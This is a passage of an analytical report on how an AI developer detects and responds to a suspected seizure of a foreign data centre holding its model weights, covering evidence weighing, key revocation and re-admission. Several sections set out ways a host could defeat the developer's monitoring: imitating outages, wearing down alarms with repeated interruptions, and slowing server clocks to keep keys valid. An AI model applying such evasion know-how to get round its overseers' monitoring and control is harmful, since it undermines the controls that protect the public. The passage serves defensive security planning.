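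The calculations also assume that the developer knows how readings behave before and after a takeover. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) calls the assumption of one known pattern on each side "extremely oversimplified". An alternative in *Quickest Change Detection* is to describe a range of possible patterns, find the pair hardest to tell apart, and design the rule for that pair. For a data centre, that pair would be a busy normal day and a takeover by people who disturb almost nothing. If such a takeover adds only 0.1 unit an hour, detection takes about 107 hours, or four and a half days, and if it adds nothing, waiting longer will not help.

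### A host that imitates an outage

An opponent may choose when to act. *Quickest Change Detection* describes a result for an opponent who sees all the readings and picks the worst moment for the change. With Page's rule, that moment is when S is at zero, where it spends much of its time anyway. The 11-hour estimate already starts from zero, so good timing alone doesn't lengthen the average delay beyond that.

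Besides choosing the time of a takeover, a host state can affect the readings. It might switch off the district's electricity, send soldiers into the building during the blackout, and let the operator report a power failure. Neighbouring sites would also fail, the voltage sensors would record the power cut, and the operator's statement would be true but incomplete. If takeovers regularly looked like this, each sign would be almost as common in a takeover as in an ordinary outage, and its likelihood ratio would move towards 1.

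Suppose the host disguises nine takeovers in ten perfectly as ordinary outages and makes no attempt to disguise the tenth. The combined ratio of the three signs in the worked case then falls from 40 to 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 1, or 4.9, and the final odds of a takeover fall from 1:100 to about 1:820. The developer has to average the combined ratio, not each sign's ratio separately, because a host that hides one sign will probably hide the others. Reassuring signs also become weaker evidence, since the failure of neighbouring sites no longer counts much against a takeover if the host can arrange it.

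False explanations can take very little effort to produce. During Afghanistan's internet blackout in the autumn of 2025, the Associated Press reported what appeared to be a Taliban statement that old fibre cables had worn out and workers were replacing them. The statement was false. Someone had sent it to some members of the Taliban's official WhatsApp group for journalists, using a user name that resembled the group's.

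The Internet Society (2025) records the blackout as a national shutdown that followed a Taliban announcement about cutting fibre connections to "prevent immoral activities". The United Nations' *Out of reach* (2025) notes that the authorities never gave an official reason, and that their spokesperson denied the story about repairs. Nobody has shown that the Taliban were involved in the fake message. But it took its sender almost no effort and briefly misled a major news agency, so a developer should give an unsupported innocent explanation a ratio close to 1.

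A host can also cause harmless interruptions until the developer stops reacting to them, as burglars do with alarms. A man accused of stealing a Picasso and other works from the National Gallery in Athens in January 2012 testified that he set off alarms from outside the building until the only guard on duty disabled at least one, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The alarms were easy to discredit because the system already produced false alarms, which an official report attributed to dead or missing batteries, according to Security Magazine. A host would have the same advantage at a site with many genuine faults.

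A developer who applies Bayes' rule carelessly is still vulnerable to this. Forty extra interruptions a year would raise the total at the hypothetical site from 20 to 60, and the starting odds, which were 1 to 4,000, would fall to 1 to 12,000. The three signs in the worked case would then leave odds of 1 to 300. Software that learns what is normal has the same weakness. Axelsson warns that an attacker can train such a program to accept the attacker's activities as ordinary. An occupier could similarly use irregular heartbeats to lengthen the delay that a failure detector treats as normal.

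The developer can make this harder by counting an interruption as ordinary only after tracing its cause through records the host doesn't control. A run of unexplained interruptions should raise the estimated odds of a takeover, because a host preparing one has a reason to cause them. The developer should respond to every silence in some way, such as by checking the other channels, however many earlier ones were harmless.

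### Signs that are hard to fake

A sign stays informative if a host that had taken over the site would find it hard or impossible to produce. For each sign, the developer can ask what the host would have to do to fake it, and whether doing so would defeat the purpose of the takeover.

| Sign | What faking it would require | What it is still worth |
|---|---|---|
| The operator reports a power fault | Dictating a message | Almost nothing without other support |
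| Voltage sensors in the building show a power cut | Switching off the supply or altering the sensors | Little |
| Reset counters show that the servers lost power | A real power cut, or control of the security chip | Fairly good evidence that the decrypted weights left the servers' memory |
| A chip answers a fresh challenge within 3 milliseconds of a nearby landmark | Beating the speed of light, or extracting the chip's key | Strong evidence that the chip is nearby, and none about who controls it |
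| The same cable fault appears in several other countries | Damaging a shared cable, at a cost to the host's own economy | Strong evidence of a real cable fault |

A real power cut sets occupiers back only if they want the weights already in memory. Even then, they lose only a few minutes if the developer sends new keys automatically when the servers restart. The reset counters therefore deter occupiers from imitating an outage only if a restart leads to a serious check.

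Measurements taken abroad are the hardest for a host government to falsify. The Red Sea cable breaks slowed connections in Karachi as well as in the UAE. A government in Abu Dhabi could cut off its own country, but would find it hard to slow Karachi's connections too without anyone noticing how it did so. A takeover could still happen during a genuine cable fault.

Hiding a sign is usually easier than faking one. A host can't remove a new upstream network from the records of collectors abroad, but it can leave its routes unchanged so that none appears. A new network is therefore stronger evidence than the absence of one. In the worked case, absence has a ratio of 60% ÷ 98%, or about 0.6, and a host imitating an outage would bring that closer to 1.

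### What guessed numbers are good for

Critics object that the numbers are guesses, and for takeovers of AI facilities they largely are. If the starting odds and all three ratios in the worked case were each wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the result would be wrong by a factor of 81. The odds could be as low as 1 to 8,100 (a probability of about 0.01%) or as high as 1 to 1.2 (about 45%).

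Turing guessed too, but his evidence was much stronger. In one example, three messages have the same two letters in the same place, and he wants to know whether the cipher has a rule that puts them there. Before looking at the messages, he puts the chance of such a rule at about 1 in 5 million, and he calls part of that estimate "a complete guess". The evidence from the messages has a ratio of about 300 million, so the odds become about 60 to 1 in favour of the rule. If his guess had been ten times too high, the odds would still have been 6 to 1. The developer's evidence in the worked case has a ratio of only 40, far too weak to make up for a bad guess.

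Turing also warns that there may be theories nobody has suggested yet. The intruder who altered Orange España's routing records in 2024 had neither taken over its machines nor caused an ordinary equipment failure, so an analyst comparing only seizure with power failure would have missed him.

Planning can distort the guesses further. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter on how intelligence analysts reason, explains that working out a detailed scenario makes the event seem more likely. So a team that has spent a month rehearsing a raid on its data centre should have someone else estimate the odds of one. Even people who used Bayes' rule at the CIA had doubts about it. The CIA's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* acknowledges reservations about the method and calls its results on the Middle East less satisfying than those of its two other studies.

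Zlotnick replies to the objection that analysts who write "likely" or "possible" disagree just as much, but less visibly. If one member of the developer's staff gives a new upstream network a ratio of 20 and another gives it 2, they can discuss how often operators change carriers and look it up. If both had written "suspicious", they might never have noticed that they disagreed.

The ratio for each sign is how often it accompanies a takeover divided by how often it accompanies an ordinary silence. The developer can estimate the second rate from its own records. Even if none of 60 ordinary silences over three years came with a new upstream network, the true rate could still be about 5%, since a sign with that rate would have a 4.6% chance of never appearing in 60 silences. The first rate cannot exceed 100%, so three years of records can't safely support a ratio above about 20. To estimate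 how often a sign accompanies a takeover, the developer has only exercises and cases from other industries.

Rough numbers can still settle some practical questions. With starting odds of 1 to 4,000, a single sign with a ratio of 20 can't make a takeover probable, even if those odds are wrong by a factor of ten. The developer can also use the numbers to work out which further check would change the answer most, and so whether to spend the next ten minutes calling the operator again or taking a measurement from abroad. Writing the numbers down before an outage makes it harder for an executive to change them during one to suit a decision already made.

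## What a false alarm costs and what late detection costs

In the worked case, the evidence left a 1% chance that someone had taken over the silent site. Whether a developer should revoke at 1% depends on how much harm each mistake would do. A needless revocation takes a working model away from customers, while a late one gives whoever controls the site more time with a running model. There appears to be no published estimate of either harm for an AI site, so any figure has to combine company accounts with assumptions.

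### Service lost to a needless revocation

Anthropic's revenue gives an idea of the scale. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) puts it at $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, or about $3.8 million an hour. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, cites a Bloomberg figure of $16.8 billion for the third quarter alone, or about $7.6 million an hour. At the third-quarter rate, a site that handled 5% of the company's business would bring in about $380,000 an hour.

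The price of the hardware gives a second estimate. Each gigawatt of AI capacity costs at least $50 billion, according to the Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. To recover that in five years, a 1-gigawatt site would need to earn about $1.1 million an hour, day and night. A site that earns $400,000 an hour would be roughly a third of that size.

The developer can keep some of this revenue by sending requests to other sites, if they have room. But leaving the first site idle saves very little, because the developer still has to pay for the chips it has locked itself out of. Anthropic, for example, spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue, and has to book much of its capacity years in advance.

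After the developer admits its mistake, servers that have stopped must pass attestation again, receive a key and reload the weights before they can return to service. Suppose 1,000 servers each load a one-terabyte model from shared storage that delivers 200 gigabytes a second in total. Loading takes about 83 minutes. Attestation adds little if nothing has changed, since a key service that handles two servers a second would finish in just over eight minutes. Servers whose attestation evidence has changed take longer because a person has to examine them. Ten of them, at half an hour each, would occupy one engineer for five hours, although the other 990 could already be back in service.

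If a developer revoked keys for a whole country rather than one building, customers whose backup site was in the same country would have no fallback. The Iranian strikes of March 2026 had a similar effect when they disabled two of Amazon's three UAE zones. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the usual recovery plans failed because they relied on a second zone in the same region.

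Customers with backups elsewhere did better. Amazon later reported that most customers had re-established their operations in other regions, according to a notice reproduced in StatusGator's *Minor Amazon Web Services outage*. But moving abroad can require permission. The UAE generally has strict rules about where domestic companies keep their data, though it let some of them move data out while Amazon worked on repairs. Customers who need their requests processed inside the UAE may have no lawful fallback until the government makes a similar exception.

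An ordinary network fault at Microsoft disrupted Outlook, Teams and Copilot for more than 24 hours in November 2026, according to Arab News' *The Microsoft global outage*. It affected Gulf businesses very unevenly. The Danube Group in the UAE lost e-mail and moved some transactions that needed several people's approval to WhatsApp. Another company also had trouble with e-mail, but its sales and logistics ran on separate software and continued as normal. A developer could ask its customers in advance which of their tasks would stop without the model. Their answers would be a better guide to the harm from losing it than the number of requests they send.

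### Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon

No developer is publicly known to have revoked a foreign site's keys by mistake. In the closest cases, companies withdrew or lost services for other reasons.

On 18 July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft held 49.13%. Microsoft then suspended Nayara's e-mail and cloud services. Bar and Bench reports that Nayara complained it had lost access to its own data despite paying for its licences, and that neither Indian law nor its contract allowed the suspension. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, which issued notice. Microsoft restored the services two days after that, before the scheduled hearing, according to Nayara's account in WorldECR (2025). Microsoft said it was still discussing continuity of service with the EU, according to Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian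 oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025).

Microsoft backed down before the hearing, so the case is poor evidence of how a court would rule on such a contract. But it does show that a customer can get a claim before a judge within days.

The damage is harder to establish, because Nayara's description of it changed. In court it claimed significant operational hardship, but once the services were back it reported "no disruption to business continuity", according to Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025). It had reason to stress the harm while seeking a court order and to reassure its business partners afterwards. The refinery did cut production, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cut to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts after the sanctions, not to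 the loss of e-mail.

Microsoft acted on a published sanction against a company it could identify. A developer that revoked access by mistake would be acting on a false belief about who controlled a building, with no law requiring it to act. It would probably have a weaker defence than Microsoft had, unless its contract allowed it to suspend service on suspicion alone.

Anthropic's suspension of two models was larger and lasted longer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a US government order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026 to withhold Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. It lifted the controls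 on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

This was compliance with a legal order and had nothing to do with who controlled a data centre. The government was worried about a method Amazon researchers had found for getting round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic maintains that much weaker models could do everything the method had produced. If that is right, a largely false alarm made Fable 5 unavailable for more than two weeks. Anthropic has an interest in that account, although it says government testers also rated its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

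A developer could get into a similar position in the Gulf if its own government had to approve the return of service. A mistake that engineers could correct in two hours might then last for weeks. In the suspension, Anthropic lost both foreign and American users because it could not separate them. A developer that uses one key for several sites would have the same problem, since it could not cut off one site without the others.

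Suspending an established model would probably cause greater losses than this suspension did. Anthropic had released both models only three days earlier, so few customers can have come to depend on them, and its other models stayed available. The company has not said how much revenue it lost.

The best figure for compensation comes from Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. Amazon waived all March charges for customers of its UAE and Bahrain regions, according to Network World's *Amazon waives entire month’s AWS charges after Iranian drone attack* (2026). DroneXL's *The $30,000 Drones That Cost Amazon $150 Million* (2026) puts the credits at roughly $150 million. If that covers March alone, it comes to about $200,000 an hour for the two regions together. Amazon was still not billing customers there at the end of April, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud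 operations to take months* (2026).

The credits measure what Amazon would have charged and leave out what customers lost when banking and payment apps stopped working. Amazon also had wrecked buildings to repair, whereas a mistaken revocation leaves the servers and the encrypted weights intact. Amazon could blame Iranian drones for the outage, but a developer would have caused the interruption itself, and its customers might want more than a waived bill.

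### After a mistake

Some of the harm from a needless revocation appears only after the site is working again. Nayara said Microsoft's decision set "a dangerous precedent for corporate overreach", according to S&P Global. Nayara owns about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of its fuel stations, so its complaint had some significance, though it came from a customer, not the Indian government.

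A Gulf government would have more reason to object. At Stargate UAE, a revocation would idle a site that an Emirati company reportedly owns and paid for. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) notes that the region's advanced chips are American and licensed, as is much of the software they run. It quotes Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a think tank, who sees the Gulf "steadily inching toward AI sovereignty". A needless revocation would strengthen the case for models whose weights the host can keep and run itself. It could also lose the developer the host's trust, and with it far more business than one site provides. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that major AI projects worth more than $100 billion are under construction in the Gulf.

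The developer may also respond more slowly to the next alarm, as the police in Salt Lake City did. If its executives insist on four more hours of evidence after one false alarm, and each hour of delay in a real takeover costs $10 million, the extra caution would add $40 million to the cost of a takeover. At a risk of 0.5% a year, the chance of a takeover in the next five years is about 2.5%, so the expected cost of the extra caution is about $1 million.

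### What each hour of delay gives away

People who take over a running site may be able to use the model at once. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A site that produces 1 million tokens a second yields 3.6 billion an hour. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that output would cost $36,000 to buy, which is trivial for a government. (A site that earns $400,000 an hour at that price would produce about 11 times as much.)

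The harm depends on what the occupiers do with the output. If it takes a million tokens to search one program for security flaws, they could search 3,600 programs an hour without the developer seeing the searches.

They can also save the answers and train their own model on them. At 2,000 tokens per answer, 3.6 billion tokens make 1.8 million training examples. Paying customers can collect answers too, but the developer can limit or close their accounts. The answers from the first few hours are probably the most valuable, because later examples increasingly repeat the content of earlier ones.

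The developer can make both uses harder in advance by writing the approved software to answer only requests that carry the developer's signature. If the occupiers then cut the link, no signed requests arrive, and they get nothing from the running model unless they defeat the hardware's protection.

A readable copy of the weights would be a much greater loss, and time with the hardware makes it more likely. Researchers have published physical attacks on protected processors, and a large site gives an attacker many chances. Suppose each server holds its own copy of the model, and each attack has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success and crashes the server if it fails. With one attempt on each of 1,000 servers, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. Revocation limits the occupiers to one attempt per server, because a crashed server cannot reload the weights. If the developer keeps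 releasing keys, every crashed server that still passes attestation can reload them and be attacked again.

Revoking keys prevents only future loss. It cannot recover a copy of the weights, erase saved answers or undo work the model has already done. It also takes time to affect servers that already hold a key. Even when a copy has probably been taken, refusing keys can still protect the developer's next model, which the site would otherwise receive as usual.

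### The threshold for revoking

These costs determine how probable a takeover has to be before revocation is worthwhile. Let p be the probability of a takeover, F the cost of a needless revocation, and L the loss that revoking now would prevent if the takeover is real. If the developer revokes, there is a chance of 1 − p that it has wasted F. If it doesn't, there is a chance of p that it suffers L. Revoking is cheaper on average when

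p × L > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + L)

With F at $5 million and L at $500 million, the threshold is 5 ÷ 505, or about 1%. As odds, it is F to L, or 1 to 100. The odds in the worked case are exactly 1 to 100. When the engineer's call shared a cable with the heartbeats, the odds were 1 to 380, which is below the threshold, so the developer should have kept releasing keys.

The $500 million is an assumption. It would be right if, for example, a theft of the weights cost the developer $2.5 billion (about 15% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter) and revoking now lowered the chance of a theft by 20 percentage points. The table shows how far the threshold moves if either input is wrong.

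| F | L | Revoke when p exceeds | Threshold in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | $500 million | 0.1% | 1 to 1,000 |
| $5 million | $500 million | 1% | 1 to 100 |
| $50 million | $500 million | 9% | 1 to 10 |
| $5 million | $5 billion | 0.1% | 1 to 1,000 |
| $5 million | $50 million | 9% | 1 to 10 |
| $50 million | $50 million | 50% | 1 to 1 |

A tenfold error in either cost changes the threshold odds tenfold, but if both costs are ten times too high, the errors cancel. A developer that struggles to put a dollar value on stolen weights could more easily start by deciding how many needless revocations it would accept for each one that comes during a real takeover. If the answer is 100, its threshold odds are 1 to 100.

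A low threshold means most revocations will be mistakes. At odds of 1 to 100, the developer would revoke needlessly 100 times for each real takeover. At $5 million each, those mistakes would cost $500 million, as much as the one justified revocation saves. The formula treats every decision separately, but the tenth mistake at a site would cost far more than the first because customers and the host would be leaving, so F should go up after each mistake.

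Anthropic accepts many false alarms from its safety classifiers, small AI systems that screen requests to Fable 5. They are designed to block some requests that are probably harmless. Each false alarm does little harm because the blocked request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user still gets an answer. A developer with spare capacity at other sites can similarly lower F and revoke on weaker evidence.

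L changes too, shrinking as a takeover goes on because there is less loss left to prevent. If 2% of the remaining preventable loss occurs each hour, an initial $500 million falls to $308 million after a day, $117 million after three days and $17 million after a week. With F still at $5 million, the threshold at those times rises to 1.6%, 4% and 23%. Evidence that justified revoking on the first day may not justify it a week later, and a developer that waits until it is certain may revoke too late to prevent much of the loss.

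In the same example, the first hour of delay costs $10 million if the takeover is real. At a 1% probability of takeover, the expected cost of waiting that hour is $100,000. Proving that the outage is ordinary would save the $5 million cost of a false alarm, so it is worth spending the hour on another check if the check has more than about a 2% chance of proving this.

The choice of threshold also depends on whose losses count. Brookings warns that theft from a foreign site could speed up rivals' work, especially China's, and erode America's technological lead. If counting such public harm added $4.5 billion to L, the threshold would fall from 1% to 0.1%. The developer's accounts also leave out most of what its customers lose in a needless revocation, and counting those losses would raise the threshold. A developer and its government could therefore agree on the probability of a takeover and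 still disagree about whether to revoke.

### How the state of the site changes the costs

F and L depend heavily on whether the servers have power and whether customers can reach them. The table applies to the site that earns $400,000 an hour, and assumes that other sites can handle half of its requests. A needless revocation stops service for eight hours if the site was working normally. If the link was already cut, the revocation adds only about an hour and a half of reloading after the link is repaired. The other sums are assumptions.

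| | No power | Running, link cut | Running and answering normally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue | $0 | $0.3 million | $1.6 million |
| Credits and contract claims | $0 | $0.1 million | $1.2 million |
| Host's loss of trust | $0 | $0.3 million | $1.2 million |
| Slower response to the next alarm | $0 | $0.3 million | $1.0 million |
| **F** | about $0 | $1 million | $5 million |
| **L** | about $0 | $500 million | $500 million |
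| **Revoke when p exceeds** | No decision needed yet | 0.2% | 1% |

**A site without power** cannot serve customers, so withholding new keys costs almost nothing. Its servers have also lost their decrypted weights, so there is nothing running to protect, and the decision can wait until power returns. After that, each hour without keys costs about $200,000 in lost revenue, but releasing them would put readable weights into machines that somebody may have altered during the outage.

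The developer has to be sure that the power is off. If there is a 10% chance that the servers are still running on another supply, L is $50 million on average instead of zero. Until voltage sensors, grid measurements or thermal images support the operator's account, the developer should treat the site like one whose link has been cut.

The most urgent of the silent cases is a facility that is still running with its link cut. The weights are in memory, where whoever controls the building can reach them. Customers have already lost service, so a mistaken refusal does little harm beyond requiring a reload.

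The threshold for a refusal is a 0.2% chance of a takeover, or odds of about 1 to 500. Silence alone puts the odds at 1 to 4,000, which is too low, but one additional sign with a likelihood ratio of 8 would raise them to the threshold. A missed staff call has a ratio of 10 if the call normally uses a separate line, which raises the odds to 1 to 400 and justifies a refusal. If the call uses the same broken cable, the ratio is only 2.6 and the odds rise only to about 1 to 1,500.

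Refusing a request affects the servers only if they need something from the developer. If they still request keys over a satellite link, the developer can refuse the next request, and each server will stop when its current key expires. At a loss rate of 2% an hour, about a fifth of the loss would occur before a server with 12 hours left on its key stopped. If no link remains, the servers will stop only if their software discards the key and the weights on a schedule.

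A false alarm costs most when the site is running and answering normally, because revoking the keys causes the outage, and both the customers and the host know the developer ordered it. The cost of late detection (L) is still high, since occupiers who keep the machines connected can go on receiving keys after every restart. But the developer still has contact with the site and can lower the cost of a false alarm (F) before it decides, for example by moving customers elsewhere first. If it found room elsewhere for the other half of the site's requests, F would fall to $3.4 million and the threshold to about 0.7%.

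## Deciding, responding and letting a facility back in

A developer that suspects a takeover has some responses that it can undo in seconds and others that may put hardware out of use for months. Little published guidance covers how to choose between them. Gekker and colleagues call current responses to AI security incidents "fragmented and sometimes improvised". *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for restricting or withdrawing a model already in service, comes closest to such guidance. However, one of its measures is to cut the power to the data centre, which a developer cannot do when a foreign operator controls the switch.

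### Five responses, from the easiest to undo to the hardest

The examples here use the hypothetical site with 1,000 servers that earns $400,000 an hour. Each server gets a key that lasts 12 hours, and the server requests a new one after six. If a key expires, the approved software erases both the key and the decrypted weights.

| Response | Evidence that justifies it | How to undo it | If the link is cut |
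|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold new keys | An unexplained silence, or attestation evidence that fails verification | Issue keys again | Works |
| Shorten the life of keys | A diplomatic crisis, or one suspicious sign | Issue longer keys at the next renewal | Cannot reach the servers |
| Move customers elsewhere | Loss of service, or rising odds of a takeover | Send requests back to the site | Works, if the developer routes the requests |
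| Stop the running machines | Odds of 1 to 100, or 1 to 500 if customers have already lost service | Re-admit the site and reload the weights | Works only when keys expire |
| Withdraw trust in the hardware | A confirmed occupation, or signs that someone has opened a server | Inspect or replace the hardware | Blocks future keys only |

The developer can afford to withhold keys for a few hours whenever the facility goes silent, because a server in normal contact always has at least six hours left on its key. At the fault rate of Meta's Llama 3 training run, about one of the 1,000 servers would crash in those six hours and be unable to return to service, costing at most $2,400.

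The drawback is that machines already running keep their keys. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* describes the same effect with an encrypted disk attached to a cloud server. The disk stays usable until someone detaches it, even after the customer disables the master key, and AWS notes that it can run for months or years without requesting the key again. In contrast, Camunda's *Key state behavior*, a manual for business-process software, warns that a running system freezes when the customer disables its key.

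In both products the customer can reverse the step by enabling the key again, but Camunda cannot recover data after a key is permanently deleted. An AI developer should therefore disable keys rather than delete them. After a deletion it would still have the weights at home, but would have to encrypt them again and send new copies abroad.

Shorter keys limit how long a server can run after it loses contact, but the developer has to issue them while the link still works. With two-hour keys, renewed after one hour, every server would stop within two hours of a disconnection, but a cable fault of little more than an hour would also begin to stop servers. With the normal 12-hour keys, servers begin to stop only when a silence lasts more than six hours. Even the illustrative year has two silences that long with innocent causes, so two-hour keys, which would add more false stops, are better kept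 for a crisis.

An expiry time is useful only if the server's clock can be trusted. *T-Lease* (2021) points out that trusted execution environments protect a program's memory but not the system clock, so whoever controls the machine can slow the clock and keep the key valid for longer. *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (2023) therefore ties expiry to a trusted clock whose error has a fixed limit.

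Another option is to limit work instead of time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that unlock a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or slows until it receives a new licence. A developer could write a similar limit on the number of answers into its approved software. But an idle server would never reach the limit and could keep the weights in memory indefinitely, so the software needs a time limit as well.

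Neither limit works if occupiers use the hypervisor to pause the virtual machine, because a paused program cannot erase anything. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses chips that restrict their own functions when an expected confirmation fails to arrive. This restriction would make the chips harder to use but would not necessarily remove the weights.

Moving customers to an older model can protect the newest one while keeping the service running. *Deployment Corrections* suggests keeping access open for safety-critical customers while others fall back to an older model, and agreeing on such fallbacks in contracts. At a foreign site, the developer could replace its newest model with an older one whose theft would do less harm. Customers who must keep their data in the country would still have a model to use.

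If the link works, the developer can order the machines to stop and ask for proof that they have. *Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a design in which the owner of a model add-on sends a signed revocation request to the protected program. The program checks the signature, overwrites the memory that may hold the add-on and returns a final attestation report with a revocation marker. Occupiers can block the request, so a developer that receives no report should assume the weights are still in memory.

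The developer can withdraw trust in a site's hardware by removing its chips from the list of those that may receive keys. This also stops a stolen server from obtaining a key at another site. A manufacturer can do something similar for all its customers. According to *Aegon* (2026), Google can revoke the attestation keys of compromised Android devices, so that new receipts from those devices fail verification but receipts already verified remain valid. An AI developer would likewise have to decide separately how much of a site's past evidence to doubt.

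### What to automate

*Deployment Corrections* favours automatic action where a person would be too slow to prevent irreversible harm, such as theft of the weights. Withholding keys is one such action and is easy to reverse, so the key service should do it without waiting for human approval. Keys also have to expire automatically, because no instruction can reach a server whose network cable has been cut. The developer's routing software can also move customers to another site as soon as one stops responding.

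Stopping a site that is serving customers should need a person's approval. A stop based on a mistaken suspicion costs about $5 million, and the evidence is likely to include things that software judges badly, such as an engineer's strange tone on the phone. Withdrawing trust in the hardware should also need a person's approval, because reversing that decision may take an inspection.

Staff also need a way to act when no automatic trigger has fired. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), a guide from the US standards agency, recommends letting staff choose containment measures by hand even where automatic ones exist. *Deployment Corrections* cites Toyota's production line, which any worker can pause by pulling a cord. Similarly, any engineer on duty should be able to withhold a site's keys.

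A temporary hold on keys can turn into a revocation by accident. After six hours the first servers reach their time limit and stop, whether or not anyone has decided that they should, so someone has to decide before then whether to let them stop.

### Fixed rules and discretion

Fixed rules still apply when headquarters is unreachable or under pressure. A minister may call to demand that service resume, or a sales director may ask for one more hour. An officer can resist such demands more easily by pointing to a rule set months earlier than by defending a personal judgement.

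A host that learns the rules can exploit them. In a trade dispute, it could cut the cable for seven hours, let the servers begin to erase their weights, and blame the developer for the lost service. To keep a seized site running, it could restore the link for five minutes every five hours so that the servers renewed their keys. The developer can prevent this by requiring any site that loses contact for more than ten minutes to pass the re-admission checks before its servers can renew their keys.

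Some secrecy helps. The developer can announce that keys expire, which may deter a seizure, while keeping its alarm thresholds private and varying each key's lifetime at random. But the operator will learn much of this by watching the site, so the rules should still work reasonably well if the host knows them.

Discretion has a different weakness from fixed rules, which is that people put off decisions with serious consequences when the evidence is unclear. Evidence of a takeover may stay unclear for days. A workable compromise is to let the person in charge act earlier than the rules require, but demand a written reason and a second signature for acting later.

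### Who decides, and by when

NIST advises organisations to state in their policy which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project, gives an example of how to divide responsibilities when taking a model offline. An incident commander is accountable for the decision, an engineer carries it out, lawyers advise, and communications staff are informed. The table adapts this example to a foreign site, with invented deadlines.

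| Decision | Who takes it | Deputy | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold keys | The key service, or any engineer on duty | None needed | Ten minutes of silence |
| Shorten keys or move customers | Duty officer | Second duty officer | 30 minutes after the alarm |
| Stop the machines | Incident commander | Duty officer, if the commander does not answer within 15 minutes | Two hours after the odds pass the threshold |
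| Withdraw trust in the hardware | Head of security | Incident commander | One day after confirmation |
| Re-admit the site | Head of security, with someone who did not order the stop | A named executive | None |

If nobody has decided by the two-hour deadline, the key service stops renewing keys. At a site still in contact, the first servers stop about six hours later, so a person has time to reverse the default. Lawyers can advise within the two hours, but their silence should not extend the deadline.

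*Deployment Corrections* uses an invented emergency to show why a deputy is needed. A model begins to misbehave after 1 a.m., and an automatic limit suspends access for most users. By 5 a.m. the security team has worked out that there was a hack, but the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team leader shuts the model down without further approval, because the company's plan allows it.

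General guidance on incident response does not always suit a facility that may have been taken over. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies, including copies of the model weights, before containing an incident. That makes sense when someone has tampered with a model on the developer's own servers. At a foreign site, making copies first would delay the response and create another set of weights that could be stolen.

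The developer should tell its home government as soon as the odds of a takeover pass the threshold for stopping the machines, or after any armed attack on the site. The government's embassy may know more than the developer does. *Deployment Corrections* advises developers to agree on contacts in advance and to alert the authorities at the start of the response. The law may not require this. When IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* appeared, most AI companies had no duty to report incidents. OpenAI had chosen not to notify the authorities of a significant 2023 breach because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. NIST warns that notification laws change often, so lawyers need to keep a current list of deadlines for each country.

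Telling the host government is more delicate, since it may be behind the takeover and an early warning would give it time to act. But an unexplained shutdown would offend a host that wasn't involved. The developer could notify the government at the moment the machines stop, using wording already set out in the contract.

### Re-admission, step by step

A site that is back in contact is not necessarily trustworthy, so the developer should work through these checks before it releases any keys.

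1. It sends every server a new random challenge and checks the attestation evidence that comes back. Servers that fail go into a separate group and get no keys.
2. It compares the chips, firmware and reset counters with the inventory it held before the outage, and lists every difference.
3. It downloads the logs that the servers stored during the silence, checks that the chain of entries is unbroken, and compares any gaps with the power records.
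4. It traces the network path from several countries and times replies from a nearby landmark. If the site has a new upstream network, the developer asks the old carrier why.
5. It speaks to at least two people who know the site independently of each other, one of them outside the host state. It asks who is in the building and who is giving orders.
6. If anything remains unexplained, someone the developer trusts inspects the servers in person.
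7. It releases keys to ten servers, then to 100, and then to the rest.

After a cable fault in which no server restarted, the first five checks may take less than an hour. An inspection can take days. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), which describes how to protect both a model and its users' data, leaves measuring the overhead of re-admission to future work, so a developer will have to time its own procedure.

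Releasing keys in stages limits the damage if the checks have missed something. If each physical attack has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, as assumed earlier, occupiers who attack each of ten servers once have about a 1% chance of getting a readable copy, compared with 63% for 1,000 servers. The developer can also watch the first ten for unexplained crashes before releasing more keys, though patient occupiers would leave those servers alone until the others had keys too.

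Suppose a developer brings a facility back in stages, running ten servers for the first hour and 100 for the next two, while other sites handle half of the usual requests. The delay costs about $500,000 in lost revenue. If a theft would cost $500 million, the delay is worth that cost only when the remaining chance of a takeover is above about 0.1%, even if staging would prevent the whole loss. A developer that has traced the silence to a known cable fault can skip the stages.

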